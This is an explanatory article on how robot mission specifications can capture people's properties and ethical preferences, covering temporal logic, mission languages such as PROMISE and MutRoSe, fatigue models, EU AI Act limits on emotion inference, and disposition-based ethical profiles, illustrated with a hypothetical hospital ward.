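# Specifying the ethical preferences and properties of people in multi-robot missions

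## What is specified when people take part in a robot mission

A robot mission is the set of tasks that a team of robots must accomplish, with their order, timing and constraints. A mission specification describes the mission precisely enough for software to read it, plan from it and check it. Engineers have mostly used these specifications to describe where the robots go, what they do there and in what order. But many robots work among people, and the success of their missions also depends on who those people are and what they will accept.

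In the research roadmap *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) write that in two of their projects, HALO and RoboChor, they are looking for ways to specify both the mission and "the ethical preferences and properties of the involved humans". A participant is anyone who gives the robots orders, works beside them, receives their help or is affected by what they do. The formal model in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly defines a system as the autonomous machine, its physical environment and the humans, including people who merely share the space.

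In a hypothetical hospital ward, there are two robots, R1, which has a camera, and R2, which does not. Within 45 minutes, they must bring medicine to a patient, Mara, and take another patient, Tom, to physiotherapy. A nurse may help. Mara objects to cameras in her room and to being woken while she is resting. Tom prefers a human escort. A conventional specification would include the two errands and the deadline, but would largely leave out the nurse and the patients' objections and preferences.

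### From a request to a formula

People usually state a mission first in ordinary language, which is imprecise. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish mission requirements from mission specifications. A mission requirement is the request in natural language or in a domain-specific language, a small formal language made for one kind of problem. A mission specification states the same mission in a logic with an exact meaning. Their example requirement, "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", leaves it unclear whether the order matters.

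The usual logic for the job is linear temporal logic (LTL), the predominant one for robot requirements according to the surveys that *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of moments. At each moment certain basic statements hold, such as "R2 is in Mara's room", and a few operators say how they must hold over time:

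- "Always", written G for "globally", requires a condition at every moment. Always, R1 is outside Mara's room.
- "Eventually", written F for "finally", requires it at some moment, now or later. Eventually, Mara has her medicine.
- "Until", written U, links two conditions. The first must hold up to the moment when the second comes true. R2 stays out of Mara's room until she is awake.

Even experts make mistakes when they write mission requirements as logical formulas. Suppose the robot must visit the kitchen before the office. Menghi and colleagues give a formula that a specialist might well write, F(kitchen ∧ F office), which means that the robot is eventually in the kitchen and, from then on, eventually in the office. A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula, although it visited the office first. Adding a second condition, (¬office)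 U kitchen, fixes this by keeping the robot out of the office until it has been in the kitchen.

Missions that involve people create more ways to get a specification wrong. In standard LTL, "until" requires its second condition to become true at some point. The formula about R2 and Mara's door therefore requires Mara to wake up, which the robots cannot bring about without doing what she objects to. A weaker version of the operator drops this requirement. "Eventually" has no deadline, so the 45-minute limit needs a timed extension of the logic, in which one can write "eventually, within 45 minutes".

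In the notation of Menghi and colleagues, a basic statement can describe a robot's location, a robot's action or a condition of the environment. There is no separate category for people, so "Mara is awake" would have to be classed as a condition of the environment, like "there is an obstacle in the corridor".

### What software does with a specification

A plan is a course of action that accomplishes the mission, divided among those who will carry it out. A planner is software that searches for a plan. The planner needs a description of the starting state, the goals, and the available actions, including the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes.

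Planners use hard and soft constraints. Every plan must meet the hard constraints. A plan may break a soft constraint, but doing so adds a penalty, and the planner tries to keep the total penalty low. On the ward, one plan sends R2 to Mara with the medicine while the nurse walks with Tom. Another sends R1 to Mara and R2 with Tom. Both can complete the errands in time, so a planner given only the errands and the deadline has no basis for choosing the first. Adding Mara's objection to cameras and Tom's wish for a human escort rules out the second plan if they are hard constraints and penalizes it if they are soft.

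Model checking tests a design before anyone relies on it. A model checker takes a model of the system and a property, such as "R1 never enters Mara's room", and searches all the model's possible behaviour for a case that breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns it to the engineer as a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds in the model, but it may not hold in a real ward if the model omits something, such as visitors moving the furniture.

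In controller synthesis, software builds a controller from the specification and guarantees that the controller meets it under stated assumptions. Unlike a simple plan, which is a fixed list of steps, a controller chooses each step based on what has just happened, so it can cope with Mara falling asleep while R2 is on its way. The guarantee no longer holds if an assumption fails, for example if one assumption is that the nurse answers every call within five minutes and one day the nurse takes ten.

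### Facts about people, and their wishes

A specification has to treat human properties and ethical preferences differently. A human property is a fact about a participant that matters to the plan, such as ability, fatigue, location, injury or consent. For example, Mara's resting and the nurse's being busy are both human properties. An ethical preference is what a participant wants the robots to do or avoid for moral reasons, where the law leaves room for choice.

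A person's properties and preferences can be misspecified in different ways. A sensor may report that Mara is awake when she is asleep, and the nurse can look through the door and correct it. The nurse can't see whether Mara minds being woken, so Mara has to say so or someone has to infer it from what she does. Her preference may also change by next week. Autili and colleagues say it is inherently hard to profile people accurately by their moral preferences, and they want the system to keep eliciting those preferences for as long as it is in use.

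Consent is hard to classify. A hospital can record whether Mara has agreed to a camera as a fact, but her agreement is a choice that she can take back. Tom's wish is also hard to classify, because he may feel that a robot escort is undignified, or he may just like company. Autili and colleagues would probably count it as ethical in either case, since robots in their nursing-home example must hand over to human caregivers when a resident needs compassion.

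Most preferences take effect only once a relevant fact is known. *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, an essay from the L'Aquila group's older EXOSOUL project, gives the example of two rented self-driving cars, A and B, that want the same parking space. Both have a default rule that the closer car gets it, and A is closer. B's passenger is in weak health and has chosen to disclose it. A's passenger has a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions) to be generous to people in weak health, so A leaves the space to B. The essay rightly presents this as a link between ethics and privacy, because the disposition would not have applied if B's passenger had kept the illness private.

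### Hard and soft ethics

The phrase "where the law leaves room for choice" comes from a distinction in philosophy. *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) divides digital ethics into hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning that makes or shapes the law, including reasoning that challenges bad law, as in Floridi's example of the fight against apartheid. Soft ethics covers the same moral ground but is about what someone ought to do "over and above the existing regulation", having already complied with it.

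Floridi was thinking mainly of companies and governments, and hoped that soft ethics would help them be good corporate citizens. The L'Aquila group applied the idea to individuals. In their usage, the producer of a system is responsible for hard ethics, and soft ethics covers the user's personal moral preferences. The group also changed the meaning of hard ethics slightly. For Floridi it is what shapes the law, but for the group it is more or less the law itself, the rules binding on everyone. *Human-Robot Ethical Collaboration through Adaptive Business Processes* (Janjua, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) still contrasts "hard" normative requirements with subjective values and preferences.

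A queue shows why the soft part matters. Software that serves people strictly in order of arrival is fair in its developer's view, but it may stop a man from giving his place to an older woman behind him, which no law forbids and which he thinks is right. The example is again from *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, which criticizes digital systems for making procedures more rigid than the law requires. If the user expresses no preference, the system follows the law and the producer's default, which in this case is first come, first served.

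Floridi held that soft ethics is legitimate only where the law is already morally sound, a condition that the engineering papers tend to overlook. He thought the European Union met this condition, but that the United States, among others, still needed hard ethics to change its rules. The status of Mara's objection to cameras therefore depends on where the ward is. If the law requires her consent, R1 stays out regardless of the schedule. If it does not, her objection becomes a personal preference and someone must decide how much weight to give it, though on Floridi's view it might be better to change the law.

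Legal duties are part of hard ethics and belong among the hard constraints. Wishes that fall under soft ethics can be specified as either hard or soft constraints. For example, a hospital can treat Mara's wish to have no camera in her room as a hard constraint, even if no law requires it, and Tom's wish for a human escort as a soft constraint, so that plans without an escort are penalized but still allowed.

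### Proactive, reactive and passive participants

Autili and colleagues classify people by how they interact with the system. Someone in a proactive role takes the initiative, and their example is a factory worker who programs a collaborative robot by voice, by demonstration or in a domain-specific language, and continues to do so while working with it. Someone in a reactive role responds to events or prompts, like a nursing-home resident when a robot asks about her health. Someone in a passive role gives little or no input but is affected by the outcome, like a bank customer whose loan application an AI system assesses. De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024) called the reactive role "active" in an earlier workshop paper with the same main title.

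One person can hold several roles. The nurse who gives R1 and R2 their errands is proactive, but becomes reactive when R2 calls for help with Tom. Mara is reactive if R2 stops at her door and asks to come in. A visitor whom R1 films in the corridor is passive and may not know about the filming.

People's roles affect who can contribute to a specification. For proactive people, Autili and colleagues want a language in which patients, or staff on their behalf, can state such things as consent to a treatment or their attitude to risk. They also want people in reactive roles to be able to express and negotiate preferences, and robots to adapt to them. For passive people, the roadmap proposes protections that others design, namely less bias, better explanations and new quality standards. A passive person, such as the visitor in the corridor, has no obvious way to enter a preference and depends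 on the law and on shared norms, which experts may have written down as SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural). The group has kept the three roles in its later work, including *A Reference Architecture for Ethical-aware Autonomous Systems* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a general design that they checked through expert interviews and a scenario.

### What the Italian projects set out to do

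Marco Autili, Martina De Sanctis, Paola Inverardi and Patrizio Pelliccione, who wrote the roadmap, all take part in three projects related to the subject.

HALO ("etHical-aware AdjustabLe autOnomous systems") was a research project on shifting control from a system to people on ethical grounds. Engineers call such shifts during operation adjustable autonomy. According to SWEN Research Group's *HALO* page, the project ran from September 2023 to September 2025 and proposed software that would let users express moral preferences, such as privacy or dignity, and control how autonomy is divided among AI components, software agents and themselves. RoboChor ("Robot Choreography") is a project on coordinating a team of robots to achieve its mission. Work funded by both projects has continued to appear, including *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026).

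EXOSOUL is older, and had been running for more than ten years when the roadmap came out. It starts from a single person facing the digital world and aims to give that person a "software exoskeleton", a layer of software that blocks or adapts interactions the user would find morally unacceptable. Its researchers want to infer people's ethical preferences, give personal data built-in rules for its own use and destruction, and automatically generate "ethical actuators", components that sit between a machine's decision-making and its moving parts and stop whatever the user's preferences rule out. They add that producers could be relieved of liability, because responsibility would pass to users according to the ethics they had specified. Producers would welcome this, but a user like Mara, who only asked for no cameras, might object to taking on that responsibility.

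The roadmap proposes that synthesis take the mission and the ethical preferences as a joint input and generate a controller that mediates between robots and people. The controller would accomplish the mission "when possible" while protecting the preferences, and would detect when it must hand control to a person to avoid violating them. Autili and colleagues present this as a research aim in a discussion of challenges, and they report no such controller and no experiment with one. They base the direction as a whole on a review of literature and regulation, a two-day workshop with other software engineers, and experience in their own three projects, so it is an informed opinion about what to work on.

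According to the roadmap, existing methods for adjusting autonomy mostly switch between predefined levels, and few take account of what users prefer. Designers cannot settle trade-offs between people in advance because they do not know who will be there. The roadmap therefore calls for negotiation during operation, in which participants help find requirements they could relax. This assumes that requirements can be met to different degrees, which may not be true of all of them. Mara, for example, might accept a camera with its lens covered, or she might want no camera in the room at all.

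The phrase "when possible" is also important. If Mara rests for the whole 45 minutes and R2 cannot deliver the medicine without waking her, no controller can both meet the deadline and respect her wish. Synthesis can detect this conflict, but choosing which takes priority is a moral decision. Either the specification already contains that decision or a person has to make it on the spot.

There is also a more basic gap in the vocabulary for specifying human values. To spare users the difficulties of temporal logic, engineers usually offer them patterns, which are ready-made formulas for recurring requirements, and derive these patterns from existing examples. Autili and colleagues write that there is no clear body of knowledge from which to derive patterns for human values, and that detailed examples are hard to get even from experts.

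## Mission languages and the human properties they can express

Engineers have enough examples of robot movement requirements to derive patterns from them. Menghi and colleagues searched five years of papers from four robotics venues and collected 245 mission requirements written in ordinary language. They labelled each requirement with keywords such as "patrol" or "visit" and merged keywords that described the same problem, which left 22 patterns. Each pattern has a name, a description of its purpose and a template formula that an engineer fills in with particular rooms, robots and conditions.

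Core movement patterns describe where robots go, such as visiting rooms in order or patrolling them indefinitely. Avoidance patterns keep robots out of places, and trigger patterns make robots react to an event or wait for one. An engineer combines the patterns in structured English, a small set of fixed phrases, and a tool generates the formula. *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2024) gives a phrase for each pattern, such as "visit in order" and "avoid ... until". An engineer who asks for the kitchen and the office "in order" gets both conditions from the earlier example without having to remember the second.

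The original patterns could reproduce 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications, or 92 percent. But Menghi and colleagues collected only requirements about movement, from papers whose titles suggested that subject, so the figure does not show how well the patterns would cover requirements about people.

The original patterns also cannot express the ward's 45-minute deadline. The 2024 catalogue adds 22 patterns for quantities such as time, energy use and the probability of failure, and software translates them into a probabilistic logic. This logic describes a model in which steps have probabilities and accumulate "rewards", which can be anything that adds up, including minutes. The deadline could become P≥0.95(F[0,45] delivered), which means that Mara has her medicine within 45 minutes with a probability of at least 95 percent. Menghi and colleagues could express 20 of the 21 quantitative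 requirements in their benchmark, and their software translated 15 of those 20 automatically.

### The ward mission in temporal logic

Let m stand for Mara's room. The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if ... then", and X means "at the next moment". Leaving out the deadline, part of the ward mission looks like this:

- F delivered ∧ F tom_at_physio. Eventually Mara has her medicine, and eventually Tom is at physiotherapy.
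- G((R1 in m ∧ ¬consent) → ¬(R1 exec film)). Always, if R1 is in Mara's room and she has not consented, its camera is off.
- G((¬(R2 in m) ∧ X(R2 in m)) → awake). Whenever R2 is about to enter Mara's room, she is awake.

The camera rule names only R1, so a larger team would need a copy for every robot with a camera.

The last formula restricts only the moment of entry. A simpler rule could require Mara to be awake whenever R2 is in her room, but R2 would break it each time she dozed off during a visit, and no controller could prevent that. The camera rule has a smaller version of the same problem. If Mara withdraws her consent while R1 is filming, the camera has to be off at that moment. An engineer can give R1 one step to react by writing X before the camera condition, but R1 may then keep filming Mara for that step.

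The pattern "avoid Mara's room until she consents" differs from the formula with "always", which checks her consent at every moment. The pattern requires only that she has consented at some time before R1 enters, so R1 may still go in after she changes her mind. It also keeps R1 out of the room altogether until she consents, although she objects only to the camera.

A robot can follow the camera rule only if its software can work out, at every moment, whether each part is true. To check "R1 is in Mara's room", the software needs a positioning sensor and a map that marks where the room begins. If R1 stands in the corridor and films through the open door, it complies with the rule, although Mara would probably object. "The camera is off" might mean that the camera has no power or that R1 is using it to steer without storing any images, and Mara may well care about the difference.

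The condition "Mara has consented" needs a record that someone keeps up to date. It is false until somebody enters her consent, so the rule treats a missing answer as a refusal. An engineer could just as easily have used the condition "Mara has refused". Both conditions give the same result for patients who have answered, but if nobody has asked a patient, the first keeps the camera off and the second allows it on. The engineer's choice of variable therefore determines whether the camera is opt-in or opt-out.

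### PROMISE and MutRoSe

A nurse is unlikely to write any of these formulas. *High-Level Mission Specification for Multiple Robots* (García, Pelliccione and colleagues, 2019) presents PROMISE, a domain-specific language intended to spare users from writing them. Users specify a mission as text or as a diagram by choosing tasks (the movement, avoidance and trigger patterns) and joining them with operators. "Sequence" runs tasks in order. "Fallback" tries alternatives until one works. "Event handler" interrupts a robot's default behaviour when something happens and resumes it afterwards. "Parallel" is always the top operator and gives each robot its own branch.

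Slightly simplified, R2's errand would be:

```
parallel { R2(
  eventHandler(
    default( delegate(wait locations corridor) )
    except mara_awake( sequence(
      delegate(visit locations mara_room
               stoppingEvents mara_asleep),
      delegate(simpleAction actions give_medicine) )) ) ) }
```

R2 waits in the corridor, goes to Mara when she is awake, and suspends the visit if she falls asleep on the way. A compiler turns the mission into a temporal logic file for each robot. It also generates a plain English version so users can check whether they specified what they meant.

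A PROMISE mission declares robots, locations, events and actions, but not people, so Mara appears only in the names of a room and two events. An event consists of a short name and a free-text description. The meaning of "mara_awake" therefore depends on how the programmer who connects it to a sensor interprets it.

García and colleagues ran PROMISE missions in simulation and on real robots, including three from the household-robot competition RoboCup@Home, though they simulated difficult actions such as grasping. In the first of two small user studies, nine PhD students in L'Aquila attended a two-hour lecture and then specified a mission in both LTL and PROMISE. The students were not confident that their missions were correct. They also needed a way to merge tasks, such as doing something at each place on a route, so García and colleagues added an operator for this.

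In the second study, six researchers in Gothenburg had a 45-minute seminar and some supervised practice. They then specified four simple missions and one complex mission for several robots. All six finished in the time allowed and took 22 to 30 minutes on the complex one. Five found the language user-friendly, but only two found the software user-friendly. None was an expert in robotics, but all were computer scientists, so it is still unknown whether a nurse could specify these missions.

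*Mission specification and decomposition for multi-robot systems* (Bernd Gil, Nunes Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) presents MutRoSe, a framework in which a designer breaks the mission's main goal into smaller goals and finally into tasks. A goal can require all of its parts or only one of several alternatives. Experts write a reusable library that breaks each task into actions and lists the capabilities a robot needs for them, such as opening doors. When the mission starts, the software reads its "world knowledge", a set of records about rooms, patients and deliveries, and generates every valid way to carry out the mission. Other software, such as the planner KANOA, then assigns the tasks to robots.

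One of their missions, food delivery in a hospital, shows how a human property changes a plan. A robot with a suitable arm can put the food on the patient's table, or a robot can carry it on a tray for a person or a second robot to take. Each patient's record includes whether someone in the room can take the food. In the test, this was true for Patient 1 and false for Patient 3, so for Patient 3 the software dropped the option of a person taking the food and kept the other two.

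Alternatives like these greatly increase the computation needed for planning. With three ways to serve each patient, ten patients give 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. When Bernd Gil and colleagues planned deliveries on an ordinary laptop, ten took more than six minutes and twenty ran out of memory. Batches of five took about 0.6 seconds each, so splitting up the deliveries is a reasonable workaround if they do not affect one another. It would work less well if they all depended on the same nurse.

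MutRoSe treats the abilities of robots and people differently. Robot capabilities are part of the language, and the software can match them to actions. But the designer has to think of a patient's ability, add it to the records as an attribute and connect it to the right task.

### Behaviour trees, state machines, task networks and process diagrams

Patrizio Pelliccione, who co-wrote the roadmap, also worked on the patterns, PROMISE and MutRoSe. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) compare four widely used formalisms that came from outside their group: behaviour trees, state machines, hierarchical task networks (HTNs) and Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard that companies use to draw their workflows.

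The researchers first checked how each of the four formalisms handles order, parallel work, choices and loops, and whether it has explicit elements for things like data, communication and errors. They then identified nine recurring needs in 11 scenarios from settings such as hospitals, homes, farms and warehouses. These included reacting to events, waiting, timing, resuming a task after an interruption, and interacting with people, which came up in six of the scenarios. Two of the researchers modelled the scenarios in all four formalisms and reviewed each other's models. They gave a formalism full support for a need if it had a dedicated element or a standard way of expressing it, and partial support if it needed a workaround.

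| Formalism | How it represents a mission | Interaction with people | Resuming an interrupted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | A tree of conditions and actions that the robot keeps rechecking from the top | Programmers build it into the robot's actions | Full support |
| State machine | A set of states, with events that move the robot from one to another | Programmers build it into the states | Partial support |
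| HTN | Large tasks, with rules for breaking them down into smaller ones | Programmers build it into the tasks | No support |
| BPMN | A flow chart in which each participant can have a lane | Dedicated elements for human tasks and messages | No support |

Of the four formalisms, only BPMN has elements specifically for human work. A "user task" is work that a person does with the help of software, such as confirming on a tablet that Mara is awake. A "manual task" is work done without software, such as walking with Tom. The nurse could have her own lane in the diagram, beside the robots' lanes, and exchange messages with them. In the other three formalisms, a request to the nurse would look like any other robot action, so a reader would have to open the program to find out that the mission depends on her.

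BPMN has no built-in way to resume an interrupted task, so if R2 breaks off a delivery to let an emergency trolley past, it has to start the task again. BPMN diagrams also become large when a mission has to react to frequent events. Filippone and colleagues suggest combining formalisms, for example BPMN for the overall mission and the handovers between robots and people, HTNs for planning, and behaviour trees or state machines for the robots' actions. That seems sensible, although engineers would have to keep several models of one mission consistent.

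The researchers asked 83 experts to check their findings, and 29 replied. Most agreed, but three thought that interaction with people or other systems needs no special support, since one can model it as an ordinary action. Agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the experts had written works that the comparison drew on, and they had to explain only neutral or negative answers. Filippone and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The difference in human involvement does not depend on the survey, though, because anyone can find the elements in the BPMN standard.

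A BPMN diagram can show that the nurse walks with Tom, but BPMN has no element for recording that she is tired or that Tom prefers her company. An engineer could store such facts as data and refer to them where the flow branches. None of the nine needs in the comparison concerns the properties of the people involved.

### Talking to several robots

Many people would rather tell robots what to do than draw a diagram. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) studied how people might talk with several household robots that used language as well as they did. People played the robots, because real robots did not yet have the abilities the study assumed. In each of 13 sessions, four participants met in a virtual apartment, one as the human, one as a cleaning robot and two as robots with an arm. They had about 20 minutes to clean up and decided themselves how to divide the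 work.

The sessions included 78 smaller jobs, such as collecting toys or wiping tables. The human worked with several robots on 39 of them and with one robot on 19. Robots worked together without the human on 13, a single robot did five, and the human did one alone. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such an environment encourages collaboration. But they had designed the apartment to require it. Only the human could reach the high shelf or move the sofa, and chairs blocked the cleaning robot's way.

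Afterwards, the researchers interviewed participants about how much autonomy robots should have, what makes a robot trustworthy, and whether they would rather assign tasks or discuss them. The study highlights tensions over who leads the coordination, how autonomous the robots are, and what personalities they have. All 52 participants were between 18 and 34 and came from one college, so the study provides little evidence of what patients like Mara would want.

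The study distinguishes robots that understand a situation but need physical help from robots that can act but need information, a distinction that is useful for specifying human properties. R2 needs information when it cannot tell whether Mara is asleep. It can ask the nurse during the mission, so nobody has to enter the value beforehand. The mission still needs a specification, because if Mara tells R1 "not now", the software has to decide whether she means the visit, the camera or both, and for how long.

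### Kinds of human property

Ability is often the most stable human property. A patient's ability to open a door may stay the same for days, so a hospital can record it. But ability depends on the task. A patient may be able to walk ten metres but not a hundred, so "can walk" is too vague for a planner choosing a route.

Workload and fatigue change during the mission, partly because of the mission. If a plan gives the nurse three errands, she will be busier and more tired by the third than she was when the software made the plan. If the software treated her fatigue as a fixed input, it would underestimate how hard long plans are for her.

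A person's location changes even faster, and measuring it can intrude on her privacy. The nurse could carry a tag, or R1 could look for her with its camera, but Mara does not want the camera near her bed. Sometimes a less precise location is enough. To decide whether to call the nurse, R2 may only need confirmation that she is on the ward.

A person's role determines what she may ask of the robots and whom she may make decisions for. The nurse can give R2 an errand, but a visitor probably cannot. Roles can change without any visible sign, such as when a shift ends, so the specification should attach permissions to the role and require a check of who holds it.

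Consent needs more detail than the camera rule's single condition. Mara might agree to a camera for navigation but refuse one that records, or agree for today only. If she is too ill to decide, someone else may have the authority to decide for her. A fuller record would include who agreed, to what, on whose behalf and until when. The camera rule could stay the same, and software could use this record to work out whether "consent" is true at any moment.

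Momentary conditions, such as being asleep, in pain or injured, often bring a preference into effect, as with Mara's objection to being woken.

RobEthiChor, a system from the L'Aquila group, has robots negotiate according to their users' ethical preferences. It models the situation separately from the person. Its context model is a set of key-value pairs, which for R2 might include "place: corridor" and "task: medicine delivery". Its user status model is a set of conditions that are true or false for the user, such as "injured" or "elderly". This representation is simple enough for people to read and correct. Each condition can also serve directly as a basic statement in a temporal logic formula, or as the trigger for one of the user's graded dispositions.

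The disadvantage is that someone has to turn matters of degree into yes or no. If "tired" means a score above 0.5, a nurse at 0.49 counts as fresh and one at 0.51 does not. A true-or-false status also can't express doubt. A sensor reading that Mara is awake produces the same "true" at 55 percent confidence as at 99 percent.

### Modelling fatigue over time

Livia Lestingi and colleagues instead model people with stochastic hybrid automata. These models have separate modes, such as walking and resting, and quantities that change continuously within each mode. They are stochastic because some events are random. For example, a person may respond late or ignore a request. According to Liu and colleagues, the framework estimates the probability that a mission will succeed given unpredictable human behaviour.

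In a common model of fatigue, F runs from 0 for a rested person to 1 for an exhausted one. While she works, fatigue rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

While she rests, it falls:

F(t) = F₀e^(−μt)

Here F₀ is her fatigue at the start of the period, t is the time since then, and λ and μ are her personal rates of tiring and recovering.

Suppose the nurse's fatigue starts at 0.3, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.05 per minute. After 20 minutes of walking with Tom, her fatigue is 1 − 0.7e^(−0.4), or about 0.53. Ten minutes of rest bring it back to about 0.32. If "tired" means above 0.5, she reaches that threshold after about 17 minutes of walking. A planner that checks only her initial status reads "tired: false" and assigns her the whole walk. The continuous model predicts the problem, so the planner could add a short rest or ask someone else to take over.

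Because the model includes chance, the usual check is statistical model checking. Software simulates the mission many times and counts how often it meets a property, such as "both errands are complete within 45 minutes and the nurse's fatigue stays below 0.6". By a standard bound, 738 runs are enough to estimate the probability of meeting the property to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Unlike the exhaustive model checking described earlier, this method estimates the result and may miss a rare but serious failure.

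The confidence figure covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations, not errors in λ, μ or the chance that the nurse ignores a request. Someone has to measure these values, ideally for each person, which would give the hospital a detailed record of how quickly its staff tire. The true-or-false model is cruder but requires much less information about people. For a 45-minute mission with one nurse, it may be better to use the true-or-false status and let her correct it.

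### Where the values come from, and what happens when they are wrong

A value may come from a hospital record, a sensor, a member of staff or the person herself. The system may also infer it from other data, such as "asleep" from a dark room and no movement in the bed. Records tend to be out of date, sensors make mistakes, and people may not want to admit that they are tired. A specification that stores only the value leaves out the information needed to judge whether it is reliable. It could at least also store where the value came from and when it was recorded.

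Errors in the record of a person's abilities have different effects depending on whether they overstate or understate those abilities. If Patient 3's record in the MutRoSe example wrongly lists her as able to take food from a tray, the software may choose a plan that fails at her bedside. The robot will detect that the tray is still full, and someone can help. If the record wrongly lists her as unable, a robot puts the food on her table, the mission succeeds, and nobody finds the error. But she has lost a chance to do something for herself, and the hospital has used a more capable robot than it needed.

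A wrong consent value is harder to detect. If the record shows Mara's consent when she has refused, R1 films her, and neither model checking before the mission nor monitoring during it can reveal the mistake, because both check the camera rule against the record. The record needs some outside means of correction, such as a light on R1 that shows when the camera is on and a simple way for Mara to object.

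As a precaution, a robot can treat old or missing values as unknown and then assume whichever answer protects the person. This works for the camera, because wrongly assuming that Mara has not consented does little harm. It works less well for sleep, because if R2 assumes that she is asleep whenever it is unsure, she could go without her medicine all afternoon when a sensor breaks. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the default for each property, and for some properties the best default is to ask a person.

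### Legal limits on inferring emotions

Filippone and colleagues write that robots may also need to adapt to people's intentions and potentially to their emotional cues, for example to decide when a person should take control. On the ward, R2 could ask the nurse for less help when she sounds stressed.

That would probably be illegal in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines from the same month, these exceptions are narrow, and general monitoring of stress at work does not count as a safety measure.

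The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion, and give the example of detecting tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A specification may therefore use the nurse's fatigue as a property where it may not use her frustration, although fatigue data can still count as health data under EU data protection law. Fatigue may be hard to separate from emotion in practice, since a system that detects tiredness from a face or voice could also detect mood.

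The prohibition aims to protect workers and students, and the ward is the nurse's workplace but not Mara's. A system that inferred only Mara's emotions would more likely fall into the Act's high-risk category, which allows such systems under strict requirements. R1 would have to avoid analysing the nurse whenever she was in the room, which is difficult when the camera films both of them. The nurse can still tell the robots that she is under strain, for example by pressing a button, because the prohibition covers inferring her emotions, not her reporting them.

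## Recording a person's ethical preferences in a profile

The L'Aquila group records a person's ethical preferences in an ethical profile, which lists her dispositions and grades each one by its importance in a given context. The profile is separate from the user status, which can record that she is injured or in a hurry, but not what she thinks robots should do about it.

### What a disposition is

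In philosophy, a disposition is a property that shows only under certain conditions. Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Representing Humans’ Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, give the examples of a glass disposed to break if someone drops it on a hard surface, a sugar cube disposed to dissolve in hot tea, and a courageous person disposed to face challenges in a dangerous situation. Each disposition pairs a stimulus, such as danger, with a manifestation, such as facing challenges. A glass is fragile even if no one ever drops it. Dispositions also come in degrees, since a thin glass is more fragile than a sturdy vase and some people are more courageous than others.

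In the simplest definition, something has a disposition if it would show the manifestation M when the stimulus S occurred. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) write this as D(x) ↔ (S(x) → M(x)) in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*. The → has to mean "would", because under the ordinary "if ... then" of logic, anyone who had never been in danger would count as courageous.

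Philosophers have found counterexamples to the "would" version too. For instance, a fragile glass packed in foam does not break when it falls. Donati and colleagues respond by including in the stimulus every condition that must hold, such as the absence of foam. This is easier for a glass than for a person. As they point out, someone known for her kindness may be cold to people when she is overwhelmed at work, and it would be hard to list everything that might have this effect.

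The group chose dispositions for soft ethics mainly because soft ethics depends on context. A man may give up his place in a hospital queue but keep it at an airport without having changed his values. Dispositions also let researchers describe what a person tends to do without judging whether it is right. Researchers can identify a person's dispositions by asking questions or watching what the person does, much as economists infer preferences from choices.

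### Grades and the ethical impact of a task

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) defines an ethical profile as a pair (D, R), where D is a set of dispositions and R is a set of orderings of D, one for each context. The function rank(d, C) gives disposition d a whole-number grade in context C. A disposition that comes below another in a context's ordering has a grade no higher than the other's in that context. The ordering can be partial because some dispositions do not apply, and so have no grade, in some contexts.

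Their main example is Alice, an athlete with a leg injury, who gives these grades:

| Disposition | Status that activates it | Grade at the airport | Grade in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give precedence to elderly people | Elderly | 2 | 2 |
| Give precedence to injured people | Injured | 3 | 4 |
| Give precedence to people in an emergency | Boarding emergency | 5 | 5 |
| Give precedence to people travelling with a pet | Pet owner | 2 | None |
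| Give precedence to people with serious medical conditions | Reduced oxygen | None | 3 |

At the airport, the elderly and pet owners tie for the lowest grade, with injured people above them and emergencies at the top.

A grade has no effect until someone's status activates the disposition. To score a task t in context C for a person with status S, the software finds the dispositions that S activates and t affects, and adds up their grades:

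impact(t, C, S) = Σ ± rank(d, C)

The sign is plus if the task has a positive effect on the disposition and minus if it has a negative one.

At the airport, Alice and an elderly traveller, Bob, each have a robot that pushes their wheelchair, and both robots need to use a lift with room for only one. Alice's injury gives her claim a score of 3. Bob is elderly and his flight is about to leave, so his claim scores 2 + 5 = 7. Once Alice's robot has both facts about Bob, it lets him go first. Both scores use Alice's grades because her robot is working out what she would consider right. Alice also suffers from crowd anxiety, but this adds nothing to her score because none of her dispositions corresponds to it.

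In the hospital, Alice's injury counts for 4 and her reduced oxygen for 3, so her claim scores 7. Bob is still elderly but has no flight to catch, so by her grades his claim scores 2. Her higher grade for injury accounts for only one point of the difference, most of which comes from changes in the two people's circumstances.

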